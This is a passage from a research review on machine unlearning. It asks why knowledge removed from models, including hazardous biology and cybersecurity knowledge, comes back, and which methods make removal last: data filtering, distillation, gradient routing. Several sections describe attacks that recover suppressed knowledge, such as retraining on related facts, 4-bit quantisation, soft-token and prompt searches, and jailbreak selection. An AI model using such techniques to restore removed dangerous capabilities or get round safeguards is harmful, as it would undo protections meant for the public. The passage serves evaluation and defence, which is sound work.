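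The researcher worked with downloaded weights, but in a commercial fine-tuning service the provider chooses the learning rate and the length of training, and can test the resulting model before the customer uses it. A provider that relies on unlearning would have to repeat its tests for hazardous knowledge after every customer's fine-tuning run, including runs on harmless data.

### Downloaded weights

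Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it on the forgotten material, but a higher score may only mean that the model learned the material again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others unrelated to them. Only the tendency to answer correctly instead of hiding the answer can carry over from the retrained facts to the tested ones.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. Their facts came from 20th-century history, from MMLU, and from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They divided each set into five groups of 157, retrained the unlearned model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They then computed

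recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model,

with both accuracies measured on the fifth group after the same retraining. Retraining the original model too is important, because some of the improvement could come from practice with the format of the questions. Their figure of at least 88% for pretraining knowledge is this rate, and it covers runs in which unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material.

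Two further experiments show that the test detects hidden facts and finds little when there are none. In the first, Deeb and Roger made up birthdays for random names and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Even its best run reached only 31.2% accuracy on the birthdays left out of retraining, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In the second, they created a model that was certain to contain hidden knowledge. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of these raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

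Deeb and Roger's results suggest that the retain term, which penalises changes to weights that ordinary text also needs, is not the main reason knowledge survives unlearning. When they made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the forgotten history. The knowledge also often came back when they left out the retain term altogether. Something else about the unlearning runs must have left it in place. The results are consistent with an implicit bias but do not identify which one.

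The results were different for the invented birthdays, which the model learned in fine-tuning. Their recovery rate stayed high after RMU but was below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model answered every question correctly, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so those two methods may have erased nearly all of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, though they tested only one dataset of this kind.

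This is another reason for caution about the recovery rates in Gupta and colleagues' study, which also used facts from fine-tuning. Prompts reportedly recovered more than 70% of the TOFU facts after unlearning with NPO, a method closely related to gradient ascent. That would have been impossible if NPO had erased those facts as thoroughly as gradient ascent seems to have erased the birthdays. The models and methods differ, so both results could still be right.

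Deeb and Roger's test can also miss hidden knowledge. If a separate mechanism hid each fact, retraining the model on some facts might not reveal the others.

### Recovery by rounding

Some knowledge comes back without any training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. 4-bit quantisation rounds each weight to one of only 16 values. According to *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, which cites experiments from 2024, 4-bit quantisation restores a substantial fraction of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed.

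Rounding can do this because it discards small changes. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart, an original weight is 0.32, and unlearning moves it to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so after compression this weight is the same in the unlearned model as in the original. If unlearning had moved the weight to 0.36, it would round to 0.4 and the change would remain. With eight bits, the permitted values are about 17 times closer together, so rounding should cancel far fewer changes.

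Rounding a model's weights involves no data or gradient descent, so it can't teach the model anything. When it restores knowledge, that is probably because unlearning had moved many of the relevant weights by less than the gap between permitted values. This is unusually direct evidence that unlearning makes only small changes, but much weaker evidence on whether those changes were small because training prefers simple functions.

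Quantisation can also restore removed knowledge when nobody is attacking the model. Developers and users routinely quantise models to run them on cheaper hardware. A developer could test an unlearned model at full precision, find that it fails the hazardous questions, and then release a quantised version that answers them.

### When the search supplies the answer

A strong enough attack can make a model produce information it never had. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that add soft tokens to a prompt. A soft token is a list of numbers that replaces a word's internal representation, and someone with access to the model's weights can adjust those numbers until the model gives a chosen answer.

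Chen and colleagues counted how many soft tokens it took to extract TOFU answers from two Llama models after seven kinds of unlearning. The averages ranged from 3.06 to 3.40. But models that had never learned the answers needed averages of 3.07 and 3.11, and no two versions of the same model differed by a statistically significant amount. A single soft token could even make a model output 150 random characters.

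This happens because the soft tokens themselves contain the answer. Chen and colleagues chose each random character from 94 possibilities, so 150 characters hold about 980 bits of information. In Llama-2-7B, one soft token is 4,096 numbers, which can hold about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. A search that adjusts those numbers to fit a known answer can store that answer in the prompt.

Searches that use ordinary words have a milder version of this problem. In Rybak and colleagues' method, the model that writes the prompts sees the hidden answer and could work hints into them. Even without hints, picking the most successful prompt helps the search find correct answers to multiple-choice questions by chance. If a model knew nothing and guessed afresh among four options for each new prompt, ten prompts would produce at least one correct answer on 94% of the questions. Real guesses are less independent,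 but a recovery rate of 93% after thousands of attempts is still weak evidence that the model knew 93% of the answers. The TOFU results are more convincing because a model is unlikely to produce a detailed sentence about an invented author by chance.

How researchers pick the best result greatly affects the score. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses a model's highest accuracy under any of a diverse set of jailbreaks. If this means choosing one jailbreak for the whole test, luck adds little. On WMDP's roughly 1,270 biology questions, the best of ten sets of pure guesses would average about 27%. If the best of the ten guesses were chosen separately for each question, the average would rise to about 94%.

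### What a recovered answer looks like

Multiple-choice scores measure only which option a model prefers, so a model can regain its score without regaining the ability to explain its answers. The researcher who fine-tuned models on mathematics problems also raised their biology scores by cancelling a shift that unlearning had caused in their activations. For two models treated with versions of RMU, the researcher then read the models' explanations for questions where the answer had changed. Only 40% and 47% of the explanations supported the correct answer. The rest contradicted the chosen option, were irrelevant to it or made no sense.

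Even on questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, only 63% and 60% of the explanations held up. Unlearning had damaged the models' ability to explain anything about the subject, including answers they had never lost, so the failed explanations do not mean that more than half of the recovery was false. The recovered answers were somewhat less trustworthy than this baseline, but the samples were small.

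Multiple-choice tests can hide severe damage too. The NPO model scored 54.6% on MMLU, yet it wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. Judged by its scores alone, it would have seemed reasonably capable and free of the hazardous knowledge. After "I don't know" training, which was meant to make it safer, another model no longer refused harmful requests, although the original had refused 98% of them.

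A broken model can also look secure. In Rybak and colleagues' tests on biology, gradient ascent with a retain term resisted the search best, at 31%. The model that could only guess on MMLU was made by applying the same method to the same Llama model, and is apparently available from the same public collection. The model in the biology tests may therefore have resisted the search because it could hardly answer any question, not because it had lost its knowledge of biology in particular.

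### What a sound test needs

Comparing the model with one that never learned the material, like Lee and colleagues' English-only model, would fix most of these problems, as well as the problem with relearning times. The attacks on both models should use the same number of attempts and the same judge.

With three scores, all taken after the same attack, we can correct the recovery rate for what a model could learn or guess:

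corrected rate = (unlearned − never learned) / (original − never learned).

Suppose the original model scores 95%, the unlearned model 33%, and a model that never learned the material 31%. The simple recovery rate is 33 divided by 95, or 35%, but the corrected rate is only 3%. The correction matters less when most of the knowledge has survived. If the same three models scored 70%, 61.6% and 25%, the simple rate would be 88% and the corrected rate 81%.

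Researchers should also run the attack on the original model, to show how much it could recover at best. Gupta and colleagues did this, and without the comparison their 72.8% for NPO would have looked like a partial success. If the attack fails on the unlearned model, researchers should also test it on a model known to hide the information, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment with half the layers frozen. If it fails there too, its failure on the unlearned model is little evidence that the information was removed.

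Researchers should also look at written answers, general ability and refusals. They should repeat the training with different random seeds, because if they compare against only one retrained model, they may mistake chance variation for a trace of the forgotten material.

When the removed knowledge was learned in pretraining, the expensive part of measuring how much comes back is usually training a comparison model that never learned it. It is cheaper to retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others unrelated to them, as Deeb and Roger did.

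### From research models to products

The language models in these recovery experiments have one to eight billion weights. Researchers either did the unlearning themselves or used unlearned models that others had released for research. The results therefore apply most directly to small open-weight models, where an attacker would have the same access as the researchers.

What happens in larger models is less certain. They may store facts more redundantly, which would make erasure harder, but they may also separate subjects more cleanly. Ji and colleagues found that larger Qwen models lost the effects of alignment training faster. This suggests that size does not make the effects of later training last, though the alignment training was not designed to remove knowledge.

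Automated searches probably overstate the danger from ordinary users when a chatbot is available only through conversation. Rybak and colleagues' program had the correct answer, so it could check whether it had succeeded. A user trying to learn a dangerous fact doesn't have the answer and might not recognise it among many plausible but false ones. The provider might also notice thousands of attempts at one question. The searches are more relevant to someone checking whether a particular private or copyrighted text is still in the model, because that person already has the text.

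According to *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), AI firms say they can remove music from trained models, and a project called the Machine Unlearning Hub tries to separate such claims from marketing. A musician could not check such a claim by asking the model for a particular song. If the model produced nothing similar, the song might only be suppressed, and if it produced something close, it might have learned the style from other recordings. Telling these possibilities apart would require comparing the model with one trained without the song, which usually only the company could provide.

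## What makes removal last

If removed knowledge returns because unlearning leaves most of the old weights almost unchanged, methods that change those weights more should slow its return. Every attempt to make removal last therefore also tests this explanation of why it usually doesn't. Some attempts adjust the unlearning run, but the most reliable ones so far require the developer to train a network from scratch.

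### Moving away from the old weights

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied unlearning in image classifiers small enough to retrain for comparison. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and made it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a network can recognise an ordinary aeroplane in a picture it has never seen. A network retrained without the 500 pictures recognised about half of them. Several unlearning methods also lowered accuracy on those pictures to about half, so they seemed to have reached the ideal result.

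Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the networks on the retain set alone. The retrained network still recognised about half of the forgotten pictures, but the unlearned networks' accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. The fine-tuning data contained none of those pictures and did not improve the retrained network's accuracy on them, so the unlearned networks must have retained information about them. The effect was somewhat weaker when the fine-tuning used new pictures instead of the retain set, so restoring the original fit on the retain set seems to help restore the fit on the forgotten pictures.

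The unlearning methods that were easiest to reverse had moved the weights the least, measured by the straight-line distance between the weights before and after unlearning. Siddiqui and colleagues also tested networks at points along the line between the original and new weights. Accuracy was poor along part of the line between the original network and the retrained one, but there was no such barrier between the original network and the most easily reversed ones. This suggests that unlearning had left them in the same basin (a connected region of low loss) as the original.

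To test whether distance from the old weights itself mattered, they designed methods to increase it. One adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the network by fine-tuning it on the retain set. The ResNet-18 they used has about 11 million weights, so the noise alone moves them a total distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66. Another method adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the old weights. Both made networks much more resistant to relearning than existing methods did. A third method, which created a barrier but moved the weights less, was less effective. The methods that produced the most resistant networks also gave the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

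Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. ResNet-18 rescales its signals after most layers, so multiplying the weights in one of those layers by ten moves them far without changing the output. Larger weights also make each fine-tuning step smaller relative to the weights, so rewarding distance might slow relearning partly by slowing all training. The noise method is better evidence because it damages what the weights store.

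Two older, fairly resistant methods fine-tune on the retain set with a penalty on the size of the weights. Without the penalty, the same fine-tuning failed to unlearn the pictures. Small weights are one measure of simplicity, so here a stronger preference for simple solutions helped remove the old knowledge. But the penalties also moved the weights further, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

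Rounding the weights did not bring back the forgotten pictures, although it often restores unlearned knowledge in language models. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect the results differ because language models have many more weights, so unlearning changes each one less. If unlearning moves a network's weights by a total distance of 10, the typical change per weight is about 0.003 with 11 million weights and about 0.0001 with eight billion.

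### Cruder optimisers and flatter solutions

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, kept the starting model, the data and the unlearning loss the same and changed only the optimiser. The crudest optimiser they tried is a zeroth-order method, which never calculates the slopes of the loss. It moves all the weights slightly in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses:

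estimated gradient = [L(θ + μu) − L(θ − μu)] / (2μ) · u,

where μ is the size of the move. The optimiser averages this estimate over several random directions.

In one test, Lang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight model to forget text from the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on some of that text for 100 steps. With both unlearning losses they tried, the model revealed least after relearning if the unlearning had used the zeroth-order method. But this method also removed less initially and did more damage to knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

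Alternating between Adam and zeroth-order steps avoided most of this damage, and the removal still resisted relearning better than with Adam alone, so general damage probably doesn't explain all of the resistance. Removal with optimisers that use only the sign of each slope withstood 4-bit rounding better than removal with Adam, but only occasionally withstood relearning better.

Lang and colleagues suggest that the zeroth-order method reaches a separate basin. When they mixed the weights of a model unlearned with Adam and one unlearned with a sign-based optimiser, performance hardly changed along the line between them, but it did change between Adam's solution and the zeroth-order one. This shows that the two solutions differ, but not that the removal lasts because the zeroth-order solution is in another basin.

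The linear model from earlier sections suggests another possible reason. When ordinary gradient descent reduces the model's output on the input (1, 1) to 0, the weights go from (2, 3) to (−0.5, 0.5). They still differ by 1, which preserves some information about the old weights. A zeroth-order step can go in any direction. If it moves along (0.6, 0.8) until the output is 0, the weights end at about (−0.14, 0.14) and the difference shrinks to 0.29. Along (0.8, 0.6), they end at about (−0.86, 0.86) and the difference grows to 1.71. The random steps therefore obscure information that ordinary gradient descent would leave intact. Lang and colleagues didn't test whether this happens in language models.

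They emphasise a different property of the method. Because it measures the loss at slightly altered weights, it lowers the average loss in the surrounding region, which favours flat solutions. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) pursues flatness more directly by lowering the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

minimise over θ the largest value of L_forget(θ + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

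In 2025, Fan and colleagues applied SAM to unlearning, treating relearning as a harmful change δ to the weights. In later comparisons, Lee and colleagues report that models unlearned with SAM lost much of their protection when the relearning was stronger. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues found that SAM reduced recovery only slightly and inconsistently, and often weakened the model's other abilities. These limits are unsurprising, since SAM protects only against changes smaller than ρ and an attacker can keep training past that size.

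Flatness is another measure of simplicity. In these experiments, strengthening the preference for flat solutions with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) had little effect or made unlearning somewhat harder to reverse. If that preference caused removed abilities to survive, unlearning should have become easier to reverse. But SAM flattens the unlearning loss, which is different from making the whole network simpler.

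### Strong and weak directions

To find out why relearning is fast, Xiao and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the text it was to forget. They used principal component analysis to rank directions by how much the activations varied along them. A few strong directions accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along those directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the weak directions.

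They derive an approximate formula for this from a linear simplification of training:

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If cT is 3, relearning reverses about 95% of the change along a direction with a variance of 1, but only 3% along one with a variance of 0.01.

This resembles the simplicity bias that Dragutinović and colleagues found in linear networks, where gradient descent learns the strongest directions first. A short unlearning run would then change mostly the strong directions, and a short relearning run would change them back. This remedy comes closer than the others in this section to testing whether simplicity bias makes unlearning fragile.

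The remedy, called MCU, removes the strongest directions from the activations before calculating the forget loss. Training can then lower the loss only by changing the weaker ones. Xiao and colleagues tested MCU as Deeb and Roger proposed, by retraining the model on 80% of the forgotten facts and testing it on the rest. The table shows accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, which was 57.6% before unlearning. MLP Breaking unlearns by pushing the outputs of the MLP layers away from their old directions. CIR, an earlier technique by other researchers, removes the strongest directions from the gradients.

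| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU made little difference on its own. CIR accounted for most of the improvement, and adding MCU to it brought accuracy after retraining close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%. The choice of directions also mattered, since accuracy after retraining was about 37% when Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random or medium-strength directions instead of the strongest ones.

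These low scores do not prove that the facts were gone, because Deeb and Roger's test can miss facts that are hidden individually. Xiao and colleagues describe the weak directions as holding information specific to individual examples, so changing those directions might hide facts this way. Retraining the model on the same facts, and checking whether it learns them faster than a model that never knew them, would help show whether they were removed or only hidden.

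### A fresh start

All these methods begin with the old weights. Those weights can help a network relearn a removed ability, even when its outputs match those of a model that never had it. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model, for example, quickly relearned Korean.

A developer who wants to remove Korean from a model has no English-only model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore first suppressed the bilingual model's Korean with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the result by training a network with random weights to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. The new network relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases took nearly as long as a model trained on data without Korean. The distilled networks in Kodama and colleagues' study were similarly slow to recover their missing clauses.

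One explanation is that relearning takes the easiest route, which is to reuse what the network already has. If the machinery for Korean is still in the weights, gradient descent can lower the loss fastest by reconnecting it to the output. A new network trained on the suppressed model's outputs never built that machinery because matching those outputs didn't require it. This intuition is unproven, but it fits the theory of diagonal networks, in which old features are the easiest to use.

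Distillation can also pass on what the unlearning failed to suppress. In the arithmetic experiments, the model unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, and it solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems it was meant to keep. A model unlearned with MaxEnt, which trains a model to treat every next token as equally likely on the material to be forgotten, scored 1.3% and 80%. The network distilled from the RMU model resisted relearning less well than the one distilled from the MaxEnt model, but better than the RMU model itself.

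The main drawback is the cost of training a new network. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues developed a method called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model only partly before repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets the overall amount of damage. With α = 0 the weights stay the same, and with α = β = 1 the network starts again from random weights.

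Lee and colleagues found that shrinking the weights without adding noise can also make removal last. The linear model shows why. After suppression, its weights are (−0.5, 0.5). Shrinking them with α = 0.6 and no noise gives (−0.2, 0.2). The output on (1, 1) is still 0, but the difference between the weights has fallen from 1 to 0.4. Retraining on (1, 1) with the old target of 5 then gives (2.3, 2.7) instead of the original (2, 3). A model that had never learned the old weights would end at (2.5, 2.5), so shrinking has removed 60% of the difference left by the old weights.

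In the language experiments, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the computing spent on repair, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the repair stage can use unlabelled text. The models tested had about 100 million weights.

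UNDO did less well on WMDP. It made Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, more resistant to relearning, but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they distilled it on text amounting to only 0.015% of its pretraining data. The method may suit developers who already distil large models into smaller ones, because unlearning first would take little extra compute.

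### Keeping the material out

Data filtering means leaving unwanted material out of the training data so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested it on language models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. One version discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, for the last 50 billion tokens of training, a small language model checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

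O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

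The attack took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so the computing needed would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of finding enough good training text might, especially for truly dangerous material that only experts could write. Their evidence comes from models with modest abilities. They stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP biology questions, though always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. To deal with such shortcuts, they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version of the test without options.

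Anthropic tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that a medium-sized model scored 33.7% on hazardous questions without the filter and 30.8% with it. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on tests of harmless knowledge. They did not test how quickly the filtered model could relearn the material.

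Their experiment also shows that the data is hard to label. The most accurate classifier on a set of artificial documents was a large language model given written instructions. But when they used it to recheck documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's hazardous knowledge, probably because real documents were too different from the artificial ones.

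A dangerous passage can also appear in an otherwise useful document, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The effect of filtering grew with model size.

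These ratios measure how little medicine the models learned, not how hard it would be to teach them medicine later. Rathi and Radford found token filtering ten times more robust to relearning than a leading unlearning method. They also found that filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions despite knowing little about medicine.

### Learning it in a removable part

Filtering fails when dangerous text gets past the classifier. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced another approach, which trains on the dangerous text but directs what the model learns from it into a part of the network that the developer can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve some attention heads and neurons for the unwanted subject and divide the training text into three groups:

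- Text labelled as unwanted can change only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text can change all the weights.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. They did the same with a model unlearned with RMU and with two filtered models. The weaker filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

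| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Weaker filter | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Stricter filter | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million tokens |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The SGTM model therefore needed about two-thirds that much biology text to relearn the subject, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. Since SGTM matched the stricter filter, its model needed about as much text to relearn biology as one that had learned very little of it in the first place. SGTM also made the model slightly worse at other subjects, a loss that Shilov and colleagues put at 5% or 6% of the training compute.

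To see what happens when labels are missing, the researchers trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Filtering would have removed only the labelled Spanish, so all 144 million unlabelled tokens would have entered the main network.

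This works because unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes the weights that already handle Spanish. The tendency to reuse existing features makes removed abilities easy to relearn, but here it means that new material is stored in the part that the developer will delete. Leakage was also smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

AE Studio, an AI company, developed the idea further with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that adds a separate group of neurons, called a module, to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions, but training updates the module more often than the general weights. The developer can later remove the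 module from the public version and keep it for a trusted laboratory. A model with four modules can run in 16 configurations after a single training run.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on models with 26 million to 5 billion weights. In one experiment, they trained an 800-million-weight model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject almost as well as filtering its text out of training. After fine-tuning on the removed material, the GRAM and filtered models still performed much worse on it than a model trained on everything, while a model unlearned with MaxEnt recovered almost completely.

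A simpler method worked about as well as GRAM when all the data had labels. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered data and then taught it each sensitive subject through a separate LoRA, which they could remove later. Keeping the main weights from ever learning from the sensitive text seems to matter most, whichever method the developer uses. GRAM had an advantage when half of the data had no labels, because the relevant module absorbed much of what the model learned from the unlabelled text. It also worked better with several subjects switched on at once, whereas combining LoRAs made the model worse at everything.

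The gap between models with and without a subject, measured by the computing needed to reach the same performance, widened as the models grew. But in absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks. Anthropic states in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

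### Knowledge from outside the model

A model that never learned a subject can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had read the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking did not, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes hazardous text from any source. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected against several attacks better than either did alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt.

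Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness. The weakness matters most when a model can search the web, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could then search for the information directly. It could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge depends on a small number of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere. Even for knowledge, filtering may not be enough. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general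 knowledge for filtering or removable modules to isolate.

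## Does simplicity bias explain the persistence?

We can write the explanation proposed in the first section as an argument with four premises:

1. Among the solutions that fit the data, gradient descent prefers simple ones.
2. The simplest way to meet a removal objective is a small addition to the existing network, such as a gate that blocks certain answers.
3. The addition leaves the machinery behind the ability in place.
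4. Undoing the addition takes less training than learning the ability afresh.

The argument works only if "simple" means the same thing in the first two premises. Most of the evidence for simplicity bias comes from networks trained from random weights, whereas a gate is simple only as a change to an existing network.

### Simplicity bias during fine-tuning

The preference may be weak in an unlearning run anyway. The proof by Tsoy and Konstantinov assumes initial weights close to zero. At that size the neurons grow almost independently, and those that point in a few favoured directions grow fastest. Unlearning starts from trained weights, which are much larger. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) examines two-layer networks that start from large weights. These networks fit the data quickly, before their neurons have lined up much. The neurons later gather into a few directions only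 if training continues with weight decay. A typical unlearning run of 500 steps is probably more like the early phase.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a form of compression, in which the best model minimises

bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data, given the model.

An ideal compressor uses a complicated feature only if there is enough data for the feature to save more bits than it takes to describe. On partly artificial data, networks came to rely on features in the same order as an ideal compressor would. By this reasoning, unlearning with a few thousand texts should favour a crude rule for recognising the forbidden subject. That makes a simple gate plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the ability behind the gate survives.

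### Simple from scratch or from the current weights

The main objection to the argument is that a network with an ability and a gate is more complex than one without the ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 1,000 bits to describe a network's general abilities, 50 more to describe its ability in virology, and 5 more to describe a gate that blocks that ability. The gated network takes 1,055 bits, compared with 1,000 for a network that never learned virology. A training procedure that favored short descriptions would erase the ability in virology. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* uses the same reasoning when it defines successful unlearning as the simplest fit to the retained data.

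The gate is the simpler option only if we count the bits needed to change the network we already have. Adding the gate takes 5 bits, while removing the virology capability might take 30, because we would have to specify which weights to change.

Even this way of counting doesn't always favour a gate. If a network's virology knowledge is in a separate module, as in GRAM, "set the module to zero" is a very short instruction, although it changes many weights by a large amount. Gradient descent takes small steps from its starting point rather than searching for short instructions, so a gate is easy to find because it is nearby. Calling this bias towards small changes "simplicity" adds no new prediction.

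Lee and colleagues' bilingual experiment separates the two meanings fairly well. A preference for simple functions, however strong, should have led both models trained to imitate the English-only model to a similar solution. But the one that started from bilingual weights relearned Korean faster.

### When a gate really is simpler

The best reply to this objection is that abilities in a large network share components. Dismantling one ability may disturb others, which the retain term of the loss penalises. A gate could then be the simplest option among the networks that keep all the other abilities.

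For some abilities this is true even when we count from scratch. Imagine a network that must multiply any two numbers unless one of them is 7. The shortest program checks for 7 first and otherwise multiplies in the usual way. A program that lacked the ability to multiply by 7 would need a more complicated method for all the other numbers. In general, if an ability follows from a rule that the network has to keep, blocking it takes an exception to the rule, which is a kind of gate.

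The reply is much less convincing for arbitrary facts. The year of one historical event doesn't follow from the years of unrelated events, so a network that lacks the date is simpler than one that stores and blocks it. Yet these were the facts that Deeb and Roger recovered so successfully. The neurons that store the date may also serve other facts, which would make it hard to remove cleanly, but that difficulty again depends on the starting weights. Deeb and Roger's runs without a retain term also suggest that protecting other abilities isn't the whole reason the facts persist.

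### Does unused machinery stay in place?

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, use a small model to work out which features change when a network learns a new task. Each feature i has a direction φᵢ inside the network, and a readout w turns the features into an output. The average change to a feature in one training step is

Δφᵢ = −η(Σⱼ γⱼCᵢⱼ − βᵢ)w.

Here Cᵢⱼ measures how often features i and j are active together, γⱼ is how strongly the readout relies on feature j, and βᵢ is how well feature i predicts the new labels. If feature i is never active in the new data, Cᵢⱼ and βᵢ are both zero and the feature doesn't change. The features most at risk are those that both tasks use in conflicting ways. A feature can also survive intact while the readout stops matching it. In this small-scale version of suppression, realigning the readout restores performance.

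Weight decay changes the result because it shrinks weights that receive no gradient. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, derive how fast this happens in image classifiers that learn one set of classes after another. Once training on the new classes has settled, the average signal for an old class lies in directions that the new classes don't use. After t further steps, what remains of it is

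(1 − ηλ)ᵗ × its starting size,

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. Without decay, the signal stays frozen. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, it takes about 693,000 steps to halve, so a short unlearning run would barely change it. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 1, it would halve in about 700 steps.

In their analysis, weight decay also helps protect the old classes because it limits the growth of the new classes' signal, which would otherwise make the old classes harder to tell apart. In their experiments, pretrained networks lost almost none of the ability to separate old classes internally, even when very few old examples remained in the training data.

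### Cleanup in small networks

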